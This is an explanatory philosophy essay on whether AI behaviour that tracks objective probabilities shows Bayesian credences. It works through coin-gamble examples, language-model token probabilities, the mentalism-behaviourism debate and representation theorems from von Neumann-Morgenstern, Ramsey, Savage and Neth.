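# Does behaviour that tracks objective probabilities show that an AI system has Bayesian credences?

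## What does it mean to respond to objective probabilities, and what are credences?

In decision theory and the philosophy of probability, a probability such as 0.8 can be objective or subjective. The objective probability of an outcome is its chance or long-run frequency, whatever anyone believes about it. A subjective probability, or credence, is someone's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a coin is weighted to land heads 80% of the time, the objective probability of heads is 0.8, even if nobody has noticed. A person who takes it for an ordinary coin has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads next, and will bet accordingly.

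Behaviour is chance-sensitive if it changes systematically when objective probabilities change. A language model, for example, may bet more on a coin that lands heads more often, or turn down a gamble whose payoffs vary widely. When a person bets on heads in this way, we usually explain it by saying that she thinks heads is likely and wants the prize. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the same explanation applies to a machine, and about whether such a machine computes as a Bayesian statistician would, starting with probabilities for several hypotheses and revising them as evidence comes in.

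### Two coins, and why a third helps

Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.5 and pays 20 when it does, and coin B lands heads with probability 0.8 and pays 12.5. Tails pays nothing on either coin. The mean of a gamble is its average payoff, which is 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 for B. The variance is the average squared distance of the payoffs from the mean. Both of A's payoffs are 10 away from the mean, so A's variance is 100. B pays 2.5 above the mean with probability 0.8 and 10 below it with probability 0.2, so B's variance is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 100 = 25.

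A and B have the same average payoff, so a higher average can't explain a preference for B. One way to explain it is with utility, a number for how strongly an agent favours an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If utility equals the payoff, both gambles have an expected utility of 10. If each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the last, as when utility is the square root of the payoff, A has an expected utility of 2.24 and B has 2.83. An agent with this second kind of utility would avoid A without needing to calculate a variance.

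Many simple coin experiments keep the prize fixed, so we can't tell which feature of the gamble a system is responding to. A coin that pays x on heads with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has mean px and variance p(1 − p)x², so when x is fixed, p determines both. For a prize of 10, moving from a 0.5 coin to a 0.8 coin raises the mean from 5 to 8 and lowers the variance from 25 to 16. A system that switches to the 0.8 coin may be responding to the mean, the variance, or just how often it wins.

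So a test must also vary the prizes. That is still not quite enough if tails always pays nothing, because among coins with the same mean payoff, the one that wins more often always has the lower variance. Coin C avoids this problem by paying something on tails.

| Coin | Heads pays | Tails pays | Probability of heads | Mean | Variance | Expected utility (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
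| A | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 2.24 |
| B | 12.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 10 | 25 | 2.83 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 3.05 |

An agent that cares only about mean and variance is indifferent between B and C. One that favours frequent heads picks B, and one that maximises the expected square root of its payoff picks C.

### Chance, frequency and degree of belief

There is no settled account of what objective probability is. Schwarz (2025) points out in *De Finetti's Gambit* that a coin's objective probability of heads cannot simply be the share of heads among its actual tosses, since then nobody could toss a fair coin an odd number of times. A coin biased towards heads can also land tails on every toss. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis held that a single toss has a chance of landing heads, and that this chance is distinct from both credence and frequency.

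Experiments on AI systems can avoid most of this dispute, because an experimenter who simulates a coin sets its probability in the code. But the difference between a chance and the outcomes it produces still matters when the system has to learn the odds. Stated odds are probabilities that the experimenter gives the system in words or numbers. Learned odds are probabilities that the system must estimate from outcomes it observes. For example, it might observe 86 heads in 100 tosses, which could come from a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads or from one with a 0.9 chance.

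Credences are numerical degrees of confidence in propositions. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence in an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. On this definition, someone who would pay up to 8 for a ticket that pays 10 if a coin lands heads has a credence of 0.8 in heads. According to Titelbaum's *Precise Credences*, this definition has a problem because people's betting rates vary, and when they do, it yields no particular credence. Most philosophers now treat betting as one sign of a credence among many.

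Two of Titelbaum's points also matter for machines. First, having a credence of 0.8 in rain is different from believing that the probability of rain is 0.8, since a child can be more confident of rain than of snow without having the concept of probability. Second, the rules of probability are a standard for rational credences, so someone with a credence of 0.8 in heads and 0.4 in tails breaks the rules but still has credences. Likewise, incoherent answers from a language model would not alone prove that it has no credences.

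An agent with credences weighs utilities by those credences, whatever the objective probabilities are. The objective probabilities affect its choices only through the information it has about them. If it believes coin B is fair, for example, it expects 6.25 from B and chooses A.

### The Principal Principle and its converse

Lewis's Principal Principle describes how beliefs about objective chance should guide credences. If someone is sure that a coin about to be tossed has a 50% chance of heads, her credence in heads should be 50%. It should stay at 50% even if she learns that the coin landed heads in 86 of 100 past tosses, as long as she remains sure of the chance, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only through what they reveal about the chance. The principle doesn't cover evidence that bears directly on the outcome, such as a reliable witness's report that the toss landed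 heads. Lewis calls such evidence inadmissible.

In symbols, C(A | X and E) = x, where C is a reasonable initial credence function, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any admissible evidence compatible with X. Someone unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. Lewis describes someone with credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

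It doesn't follow from the principle that a number which matches a known chance must be somebody's credence. The principle constrains things that already have credences, but it gives no test for which things have them. Suppose a marble drops into the left pan of a pair of scales for every heads and into the right pan for every tails. After a few thousand tosses of coin B, the left pan will hold very nearly 80% of the marbles. The scales track the coin better than most people would, even though they have no beliefs.

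Lewis calls it absurd that a coin's being fair should by itself fix a person's credence at 50%, "whether or not you think it is!" Either can be 50% without the other unless beliefs about chance connect them. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, applies the same asymmetry to machines: an agent that accepts an objective probability must adopt it as its subjective one, but the objective probability need not follow the subjective one. Kim then counts whatever probability a machine calculates as its subjective probability, while granting that this is only a "belief analogue", since nobody has shown that machines have minds. This convention is reasonable for proving theorems about learning, but using it to answer whether machines have credences would beg the question.

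### Where a language model's probabilities come from

Language models make the gap easy to miss, because they compute probabilities all the time. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one an ID number. The network turns each ID into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of processing blocks then refines these vectors so that they reflect how each token relates to the others. A final layer produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

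p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. To write text, the software picks a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

Suppose "heads" and "tails" are the only serious candidates for the next token, and the logit for "heads" is one unit higher. The model gives "heads" a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5, and 0.62 at temperature 2. The network's weights are the same in each case, so it would be odd to interpret the different probabilities as a change in credence. One could count only the probabilities at the training temperature, usually 1, as credences, and Keeling and Street consider this a plausible fix.

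A larger problem remains after this repair, because a probability distribution over "heads" and "tails" can represent three different things. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish them. The completion distribution describes how people continue a sentence about a coin toss, so it reflects their habits of speech. (Language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.) The response distribution describes which answer to give when someone asks for a prediction. For coin B, the most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right 80% of the time, whereas answering "heads" on 80% of occasions is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The event distribution is the only one of the three that describes the coin itself, which for coin B is 80% heads and 20% tails.

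Pretraining on raw text fits a model to the completion distribution. Instruction tuning then fits it to helpful answers, and reward training favours the single best-scoring response, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.99 may therefore be responding as an accurate predictor should to a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads. If the model has a credence in heads at all, 0.99 is a poor guide to that credence.

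Another difficulty is that token probabilities attach to strings, whereas credences attach to propositions. Keeling and Street consider several rules for deriving credences from token probabilities. Using only the probability of "Yes" ignores other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens ignores the probability assigned to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total probability of affirmative and negative tokens still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express attitudes of their own. No obvious formula combines a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

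Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model outright for the probability of the event. This question is at least about the right thing, since "80%" is the accurate answer for coin B. But that answer does not establish a credence either, because a model might write "80%" by imitating people who have that credence.

### Mentalism and behaviourism

What more it takes for the number to count as a credence depends on an old dispute about decision theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define the two sides. Behaviourists hold that beliefs and preferences are constructs that re-describe what people do, whereas mentalists hold that they are real states, as real as electrons, which also can't be observed directly. For a behaviourist, then, credences are a way of summarising choices, and for a mentalist they are inner states that help to cause choices.

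Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. Their main argument is that the evidence for a theory differs from its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. Even if choices were the only evidence of credences, it would not follow that credences are just choices. This seems right, but it makes it harder to infer credences from bets because, as Dietrich and List also stress, two theories can agree on everything observed and still differ on what underlies it.

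Thoma (2021) defends behaviourism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, pointing out that decision theory fits the choices of rats and pigeons as well as those of people, whose choices range from habit to long deliberation. A theory that makes no claims about the psychology behind these choices can cover all of them, and it could cover language models too. But attributing a credence of 0.8 to a model would then give no information about how the model arrives at its choices.

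In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers mentalism for describing agents and holds that behaviourism is indispensable for advising them. Whether an AI system has credences is a descriptive question, so on this view the mentalist reading is the relevant one. Researchers mostly seem to intend that reading too. Keeling and Street, who find the evidence for credences in language models inconclusive, note that people attribute credences to a model in the hope of insight into its processing, and a summary of its choices could not supply that.

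The line between the camps may be less sharp than this suggests. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers the view that having a certain degree of belief is at least partly a matter of being disposed to make certain choices. And many mentalists are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, the kind behaviourists wanted all along. The objection looks strongest against functionalists who don't specify how inner states interact, since those who do can look for these interactions inside a network.

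### The inference from behaviour to credence

The argument that chance-sensitive behaviour reveals credences runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent with credences and utilities would bet more on a coin that lands heads more often.
2. This system bets more on a coin that lands heads more often.
3. So this system has credences and utilities.

Premise 1 needs the further assumptions that the agent wants the prize and that its credences respond to the coin's record or to the stated odds. An agent that liked losing would bet the other way, so a failure to follow the odds would not show that it lacked credences. Even with these assumptions, the argument is invalid as a deduction. It has the same form as "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained", which fails because a street-cleaning lorry could also have wet the street.

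Behaviour that tracks objective probabilities is more sensibly treated as evidence that a system has credences than as proof, and few people would defend the stronger claim. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the behaviour if the system has credences divided by its probability if the system has none. Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 95% and 90%. The ratio is then about 1.06, and someone who was 50% confident that the system has credences should move to 51.4%. If the second probability were 5% instead, the ratio would be 19 and the same person should move to 95%.

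If the behaviour is 95% likely with credences and 90% likely without them, it is only very weak evidence for credences. Repeating the same test a thousand times adds little, since a simple mechanism that passes once will generally keep passing. The 90% figure needs closer examination, and it depends on which mechanisms without credences are plausible. A device that counts past heads would nearly always track the coin's bias, while one that guesses at random rarely would. For language models, Keeling and Street raise the rival explanation that the model has registered statistical patterns in text that happen to yield the right answers. A good experiment is therefore one that mechanisms without credences would probably fail.

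A strict behaviourist will object to this description, because she thinks that having credences just is making the right pattern of choices. But that pattern must extend across many gambles, and betting on the likelier of two coins is only a small part of it.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The system responds to probability" can mean at least four things, each requiring more evidence than the last. The weakest is that its behaviour is chance-sensitive, meaning that its bets change systematically when the coin's probability changes and everything else is held fixed. This is easy to check, and the scales with the marbles would pass if someone connected them to a betting machine.

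A stronger claim is that the choices fit expected utility, meaning that some assignment of probabilities and utilities makes each choice the best available. This rules out many patterns of choice, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Representation theorems specify which patterns allow such an assignment, but saying that choices fit expected utility still only describes their pattern.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a related claim in settings that don't involve coins. They gave each model 16 requests about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret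 as a degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. It accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers for the most capable models, and much less for weaker ones.

This is better evidence than a preference for the likelier coin, because a single number has to account for many different outputs. Smolin and Wilder hypothesize only that a model acts "as if it holds a belief", and they set aside whether belief consists in predictive success. Philosophers who think it does will take this as support for the third claim, that the system has credences. Mentalists will want to know what in the network encodes the number and whether it causes the answers.

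The fourth claim is that the system performs Bayesian computation, meaning that some internal process represents uncertainty over hypotheses and combines it with evidence by Bayes' rule, exactly or approximately. Suppose a coin is either like A, with a 0.5 chance of heads, or like B, with a 0.8 chance, and that the prior, the probability before any evidence, is one half for each. The coin is tossed three times and lands heads each time. This result has probability 0.125 if the coin is like A and 0.512 if it is like B, so the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is about 0.80 that the coin is like B. The probability of heads on the next toss is then about 0.74.

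Neither of the last two claims implies the other. People have credences but often revise them badly, and a spreadsheet can apply Bayes' rule without believing anything about coins. The right output also doesn't show how a system reached it. A system that answers 0.74 after three heads is as-if Bayesian, meaning that its behaviour matches what a Bayesian would do, however the system produces it. It may have weighed the two hypotheses, or it may have looked up the answer for "three heads" in a stored table.

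## When can credences and utilities be read off choices?

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then it can be assigned utilities, and in some theorems credences too, on which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Usually the theorem also proves that only one such assignment exists, apart from the choice of scale. This suggests that we could find out whether an AI system has credences by offering it many gambles, checking that its preferences meet the conditions, and calculating the numbers. How far that works depends on what each theorem assumes, and on whether numbers that fit a system's choices describe anything in the system.

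### Utilities from stated odds

In the early 20th century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities made sense, because ordinary choices show only the order of a person's preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. But expected utility depends on which numbers we use. With the first set, an even chance of tea or milk has an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee. With the second, it has an expected utility of 46, which is far better than coffee's 0.

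John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered the doubt in 1944 by looking at choices between lotteries, which are gambles whose objective probabilities the agent knows. Their method starts by giving two prizes, say 0 and 20 points, utilities of 0 and 1. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 on a Celsius thermometer, but they set the scale for all other utilities. We can then find the utility of 5 points by varying the probability of winning 20 rather than 0 until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a sure 5. If that probability is 0.5, the utility of 5 points is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the agent is also indifferent between a sure 12.8 and a 0.8 chance of 20, the utility of 12.8 points is 0.8. This agent's utility is proportional to the square root of its points.

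The method works only if the agent's preferences are orderly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in plain words, are these:

- Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B (continuity).
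- If it likes A at least as much as B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third option instead (independence).
- It cares about the final probabilities of the prizes, and the number of stages in the lottery makes no difference (reduction).

They proved that preferences meet all of these conditions if and only if some utility function represents them, and that this function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

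People often violate independence. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth, 2023) describes the classic case, from the economist Maurice Allais. Some people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can satisfy both.

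None of this yields a credence. The 0.5 in the calculation came from the description of the lottery, and the method assumes that the agent's credence matches it. The agent above treats a chance p of 20 points as worth a sure 20p² points. If its credences match the stated probabilities, it has square-root utilities. But its choices so far would also fit an agent whose utility equals points and which treats any stated probability p as if it were p². Such an agent would treat a fair coin as having only a 25% chance of landing heads.

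Coin C from the previous section, which pays 15 points on heads and 5 on tails, would distinguish the two agents. The square-root agent values it at 9.33 points, while an agent that gave each side a weight of 0.25 would value it at 5. So a wide enough range of lotteries can show that a system weights prizes by the stated odds in the standard way. But a spreadsheet that multiplies the stated odds by the prizes would also pass this test, and it meets all five conditions. When researchers test language models on these axioms at stated odds, choices that satisfy the axioms can reveal at most a utility function.

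### Ramsey's method for measuring a credence

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a method that doesn't require known probabilities. It begins with a proposition N, such as "the number of stars is even", whose truth doesn't matter to the agent, whatever prizes it gets. The agent is then offered two gambles. One pays 20 if N is true and 0 otherwise, and the other pays 0 if N is true and 20 otherwise. An agent that thought N more likely than not would choose the first. If it is indifferent between them, its credence in N is 0.5.

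We can then use N as we would a fair coin. Let the utilities of 0 and 20 points again be 0 and 1, and suppose the agent finds 5 points for certain exactly as good as "20 if N, 0 otherwise". The utility of 5 points is then 0.5. If the agent also finds 11.25 points for certain exactly as good as "20 if N, 5 otherwise", the utility of 11.25 points is halfway between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. We can repeat this step to find the utilities of as many prizes as we like.

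With utilities in hand, we can measure a credence. Suppose the agent has watched a weighted coin for a while and nobody has told it the odds. It is indifferent between a sure 11.25 points and a ticket that pays 20 on heads and nothing on tails. Ramsey's formula is

credence in heads = (U(sure amount) − U(losing prize)) / (U(winning prize) − U(losing prize)).

Here the credence is (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75. De Finetti defined a credence as a betting rate, which here would be 11.25 / 20, or about 0.56. The difference comes from the agent's caution about points, not from doubt about heads.

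This method, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applies to learned odds, so it is more relevant to an AI system that has only watched the coin. But it also requires more of the agent. Some of Ramsey's eight axioms guarantee that a suitable N exists and that there is a prize at every halfway point. As the textbook points out, it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to meet such conditions. Neth imagines an agent that distinguishes only two outcomes, good and bad. Ramsey's method would reveal no credences in this agent, even though it might have many.

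The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known successor in 1954. He treated options as acts, each specifying an outcome for every possible state of the world, and began with comparisons of probability. If an agent would rather bet on heads than on rain for the same prize, it treats heads as more likely. Savage required preferences to be complete and transitive over all acts. His sure-thing principle adds that in states where two acts have the same outcome, what that outcome is makes no difference to which act the agent prefers. The agent must also rank prizes the same way in every state, and its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. It must prefer at least one outcome to another. Finally, events must divide finely enough that adding a very unlikely event to the less likely of two events doesn't reverse the comparison. The added event could be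 that a long series of coin tosses comes out in one particular order. From these axioms Savage derived a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

A person can meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which concern only lotteries with known odds, and still fail Savage's. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Ellsberg's paradox, in which an urn contains 100 red balls and 200 others that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, which fits a lower credence in green than in red. But they would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue", which fits a higher credence in green than in red. No single set of credences fits both preferences.

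Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove a result closer to AI in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*. They take the utilities as given, in the form of rewards, and derive the probabilities. Their decision maker considers contracts, which specify a gain or loss for every symbol it might observe next. It must accept or reject every contract, accept any sum or multiple of contracts it accepts, accept any contract that can't lose, and reject any that is sure to lose. There is then exactly one set of probabilities under which it accepts contracts with a positive expected reward and rejects those with a negative one.

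Sunehag and Hutter note that a decision maker with only one task may not need numerical probabilities. To choose a pizza company, for example, it only has to judge which is more often on time. They also call the derived probabilities implicit, because the decision maker could be a dog, a computer or a set of rules, and could work in some other way. Their theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently consistent system behaves as if it had probabilities, but not whether it uses any.

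### Choosing by mean and variance

An AI system that dislikes gambles with widely varying payoffs may be a cautious maximiser of expected utility, or it may be following a rule that no utilities can reproduce. One such rule scores each gamble by its mean payoff minus 0.3 times the variance. A free toss of a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. Turning it down scores 0, so a system that follows the rule refuses the toss even though it can't lose anything by accepting.

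The rule prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0, but it also prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 10 or 0. No maximiser of expected utility could have both preferences, because if 10 has a higher utility than 0, the average of the two utilities is also higher than the utility of 0. The rule therefore violates the independence axiom, which requires the preference for 10 over 0 to stay the same when each option comes with a 50% chance of getting 0 instead.

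There is one kind of utility for which mean and variance are all that matter. Let the utility of x points be x − bx², where b is a positive number, and write E for the average over the possible payoffs. Then

expected utility = E(x) − b × E(x²).

The variance is E(x²) minus the square of the mean, so E(x²) is the variance plus the square of the mean. Substituting gives

expected utility = mean − b × (variance + mean²).

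Among gambles with the same mean, this agent prefers the one with the lowest variance, as the rule does. With b = 0.02, coin A has an expected utility of 10 − 0.02 × (100 + 100) = 6, and coins B and C both have 10 − 0.02 × (25 + 100) = 7.5. But because of the extra mean² term, the agent can depart from the rule when the means differ. The free coin has an expected utility of 5 − 0.02 × (25 + 25) = 4, so this agent accepts it.

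The agreement has a drawback, because x − bx² stops rising at x = 1/(2b). With b = 0.02 the peak comes at 25 points, after which further points make the agent worse off. If we set b to 0.3 to imitate the earlier rule more closely, the agent would refuse the free coin. However, its utility for 10 points would be 10 − 30 = −20, so it would also refuse the 10 points, whereas the system that follows the rule would accept them but refuse a free chance of getting them.

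If gambles can have any distribution of payoffs, quadratic utilities of this kind are the only ones for which expected utility depends only on mean and variance. So finding that a system avoids variance does not show that it has a utility function, even one we would have to infer. Offering it free gambles with large prizes is an easy further test, which a mean-variance rule will fail.

### Trading probability against utility

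Suppose a system passes every such test, and that a ticket for a prize on heads is worth 7 units of utility to it and a ticket for the same prize on tails is worth 3. At least two quite different interpretations fit these values equally well. The natural one is that the system has a credence of 0.7 in heads and that the prize is worth 10 units to it whichever way the coin lands.

| Credence in heads | Worth of the prize on heads | Worth of the prize on tails | Ticket on heads | Ticket on tails |
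|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 0.5 × 14 = 7 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |

If the first interpretation assigns credence p to heads, a second can assign any credence q strictly between 0 and 1, with the utility of every outcome on heads multiplied by p/q and of every outcome on tails by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Both interpretations imply the same choices for any gamble on the coin, because those choices depend only on the products of credence and utility, which are unchanged.

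Watching the system learn doesn't help either. Suppose a witness reports that the coin landed heads, and that this report is twice as likely if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. On the first interpretation, Bayes' rule raises the system's credence in heads from 0.7 to 0.82, and the tickets are now worth 8.24 and 1.76. On the second, it raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.67, and the tickets are worth 9.33 and 2. The second pair of values is the first multiplied by 1.13, so we still can't tell from the system's choices which interpretation is right.

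Assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, which decision theorists call state-independence, removes the ambiguity. Savage's uniqueness result depends on this assumption. Elliott (2017) explains in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that such results hold only relative to a decision rule and to assumptions about the functions that go into it. Savage's axioms don't guarantee state-independence. They require the agent to rank prizes in the same order on heads and on tails, but a system still does this if every prize is worth 1.4 times as much to it on heads and 0.6 times as much on tails.

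Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, doubt that people's utilities are state-independent. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain. We can get around that by treating "dry" and "wet" as the outcomes instead of the umbrella. But if we redescribe outcomes so finely that "10 points on heads" and "10 points on tails" count as different, the agent can't receive the same prize in both states, and the method has nothing to compare. State-independence is still a reasonable assumption for a person who bets small sums on a coin, since ten pounds buys the same things however the coin lands.

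It is harder to say this about an AI system. The designer of a reinforcement learner can make the reward the same on heads and on tails, but the trained system may not favour outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A language model told it has won 10 points typically has nothing to spend them on. It might also favour "heads" because that word appears more often in text about coins, and this bias could be mistaken for a higher credence in heads or a stronger preference for prizes on heads. Experimenters can check for this bias by swapping the labels.

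Experimenters can also test state-independence more directly by telling the system that it will get the prize either way and letting it choose how the coin lands. If the prize is worth 14 on heads and 6 on tails, the system should choose heads, and if the prize is worth 10 on both, it has no reason to prefer either side. Savage's framework has no room for this choice, because acts in it can't affect the state of the world, but an experimenter who simulates the coin can offer it. This tests whether heads is a proposition that the system doesn't care about, in Ramsey's sense. The test is imperfect because an indifferent system still has to choose something, so choosing heads nine times in ten could be a habit instead of a preference. But if the system chose each side about equally often under several sets of labels, that would be some reason to accept state-independence.

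Another reason to prefer the first interpretation is that, if the system has seen thousands of tosses, 70% of them heads, a credence of 0.5 seems a bizarre response to the evidence. But this reason assumes that the system's credences follow its evidence. We can't use that assumption to interpret the bets if we are trying to learn from them whether the system has credences that track the coin.

### Is fitting the theorem enough?

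Even if we assume state-independence, so that exactly one credence function and one utility function fit the system's choices, the system may not have that credence function. Meacham and Weisberg note that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences meet all the axioms, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem would still assign him his old credences, which he no longer has.

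The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related objection in 2000, that the same preferences also fit functions that aren't probabilities if we change the decision rule to match. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails. We could equally describe it as having degrees of belief of 0.49 and 0.09 and weighting utilities by the square roots of those numbers, since its choices would be the same. One could reply, as Elliott considers doing, that both functions put the propositions in the same order of likelihood, and so describe one state of mind in two notations, where the order is real but the numbers are partly conventional.

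We need a further premise to get from "can be represented as having these credences" to "has these credences". Meacham and Weisberg argue that no version of this premise is satisfactory. If it is an empirical claim about how minds work, psychological evidence counts against it. People will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, which is hard to explain with stable utilities. If the premise only stipulates how to use the word "credence", we learn nothing from it about the belief and desire we set out to understand. Their evidence concerns people, though, so the empirical version remains open for AI systems, and researchers could examine whether a system's choices come from states that work like credences.

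Eriksson and Hájek (2007) challenge the connection between credence and preference by imagining a Zen monk who is confident that Mount Everest stands across the valley but is indifferent among all things, so that no bet could reveal his confidence. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, replies that the monk refutes only the view that credences are nothing more than an agent's current preferences. Elliott still holds that preferences are central to what makes a credence strong or weak. If Sally believes a proposition to degree 2/3, a ticket that pays $1 if it is true has, at least roughly, a utility two-thirds of the way from that of nothing to that of $1. Elliott grants that this formula is too simple to define credence, but most rival decision theories retain something close to it. The formula could therefore be part of the right account of credence even though the monk never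 bets.

Interpretivists such as David Lewis deny that credences require a further fact behind the representation. On their view, having credences just means that attributing them is the best way to make sense of the system's evidence and behaviour. This doesn't imply that a bank machine wants to do its job well. Describing the machine as a teller fits its withdrawals, but a teller would also go home in the evening and run from a fire, and the machine does neither. Likewise, for a system that bets on a coin to have credences, attributing them would also have to fit its behaviour in many other situations.

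But Lewis did not think fit was sufficient. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, reconstructs his argument with an example. Suppose an agent's evidence and actions never distinguish between three possibilities. One interpretation gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9, and another gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. The probability-weighted average value is 7 on both, so the agent behaves the same way whichever is correct. Lewis's solution was to admit only interpretations on which the agent's beliefs and desires are reasonable for someone with its history. Elliott accepts most of this framework and concludes that theorems like Ramsey's and Savage's have little to contribute to it, since choices alone leave beliefs and desires largely undetermined.

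### Credences for partly irrational agents

The theorems so far don't apply to agents that break their axioms, which includes nearly everyone. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when the options are complicated. Standard theory gives no way to ascribe credences to her, though she surely has opinions.

The same goes for people who make simple mistakes. Neth reports an experiment in which most subjects preferred a lottery with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to one with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second is at least as likely to reach any given amount, and more likely to reach $14 or $96.

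Neth proves a theorem that covers many such agents and uses only a small part of their preferences. As in Savage's approach, an agent treats X as at least as likely as Y if it likes a prize on X at least as much as the same prize on Y. Its preferences among these simple bets must be complete and transitive, but its other preferences can be cyclic or missing. Neth keeps Savage's conditions that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent prefers to bet on, that the agent cares about something, and that events can be divided finely. Neth replaces the sure-thing principle with two weak conditions. First, the agent must like a gamble between a better and a worse prize at most as much as getting the better prize for sure, and at least as much as getting the worse one for sure. Second, if the agent prefers betting on X to betting on Y, it must still prefer the first bet when both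 also pay out on a third event that can't occur together with X or Y. Exactly one probability function then matches the agent's comparisons of likelihood.

One could measure a system's credence in heads with a raffle of 100 tickets, after checking that the system doesn't mind which ticket it holds. If it prefers a prize for heads to the same prize for tickets 1 to 74, but prefers the prize for tickets 1 to 76 to the prize for heads, its credence in heads is between 0.74 and 0.76. We don't need to know its utilities, and the measurement is valid even if the system makes Allais's choices elsewhere. However, the prize must be worth the same on heads as on a winning ticket, so the trade-off between probability and utility remains. The theorem also doesn't cover people who choose as in Ellsberg's paradox.

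The mean-variance rule does not meet all of Neth's conditions when the prizes are large. With a prize of 10, it scores a ticket on a fair coin at −2.5 and a ticket on an impossible event at 0. If we read this preference as a comparison of probability, the impossible event would be more likely than heads. But if no two prizes differ by more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33 points, the rule always favours the more probable event, and with a rich enough set of events it meets all the conditions. The theorem then assigns it a unique probability function, even though it still violates independence.

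Behaviourists and mentalists disagree about whether following the rule is enough for the system to have credences. Behaviourists, or constructivists in Neth's terms, think it is. Mentalists think the theorem only lets us measure credences in systems that have them, so we would need other grounds for thinking this system has any. Neth leans towards an intermediate position, on which comparative judgements of likelihood are psychologically real and the numbers are a way of representing them. On that view, it would be worth looking for an internal state in an AI system that ranks heads as more likely than tails and guides other decisions besides the bet.

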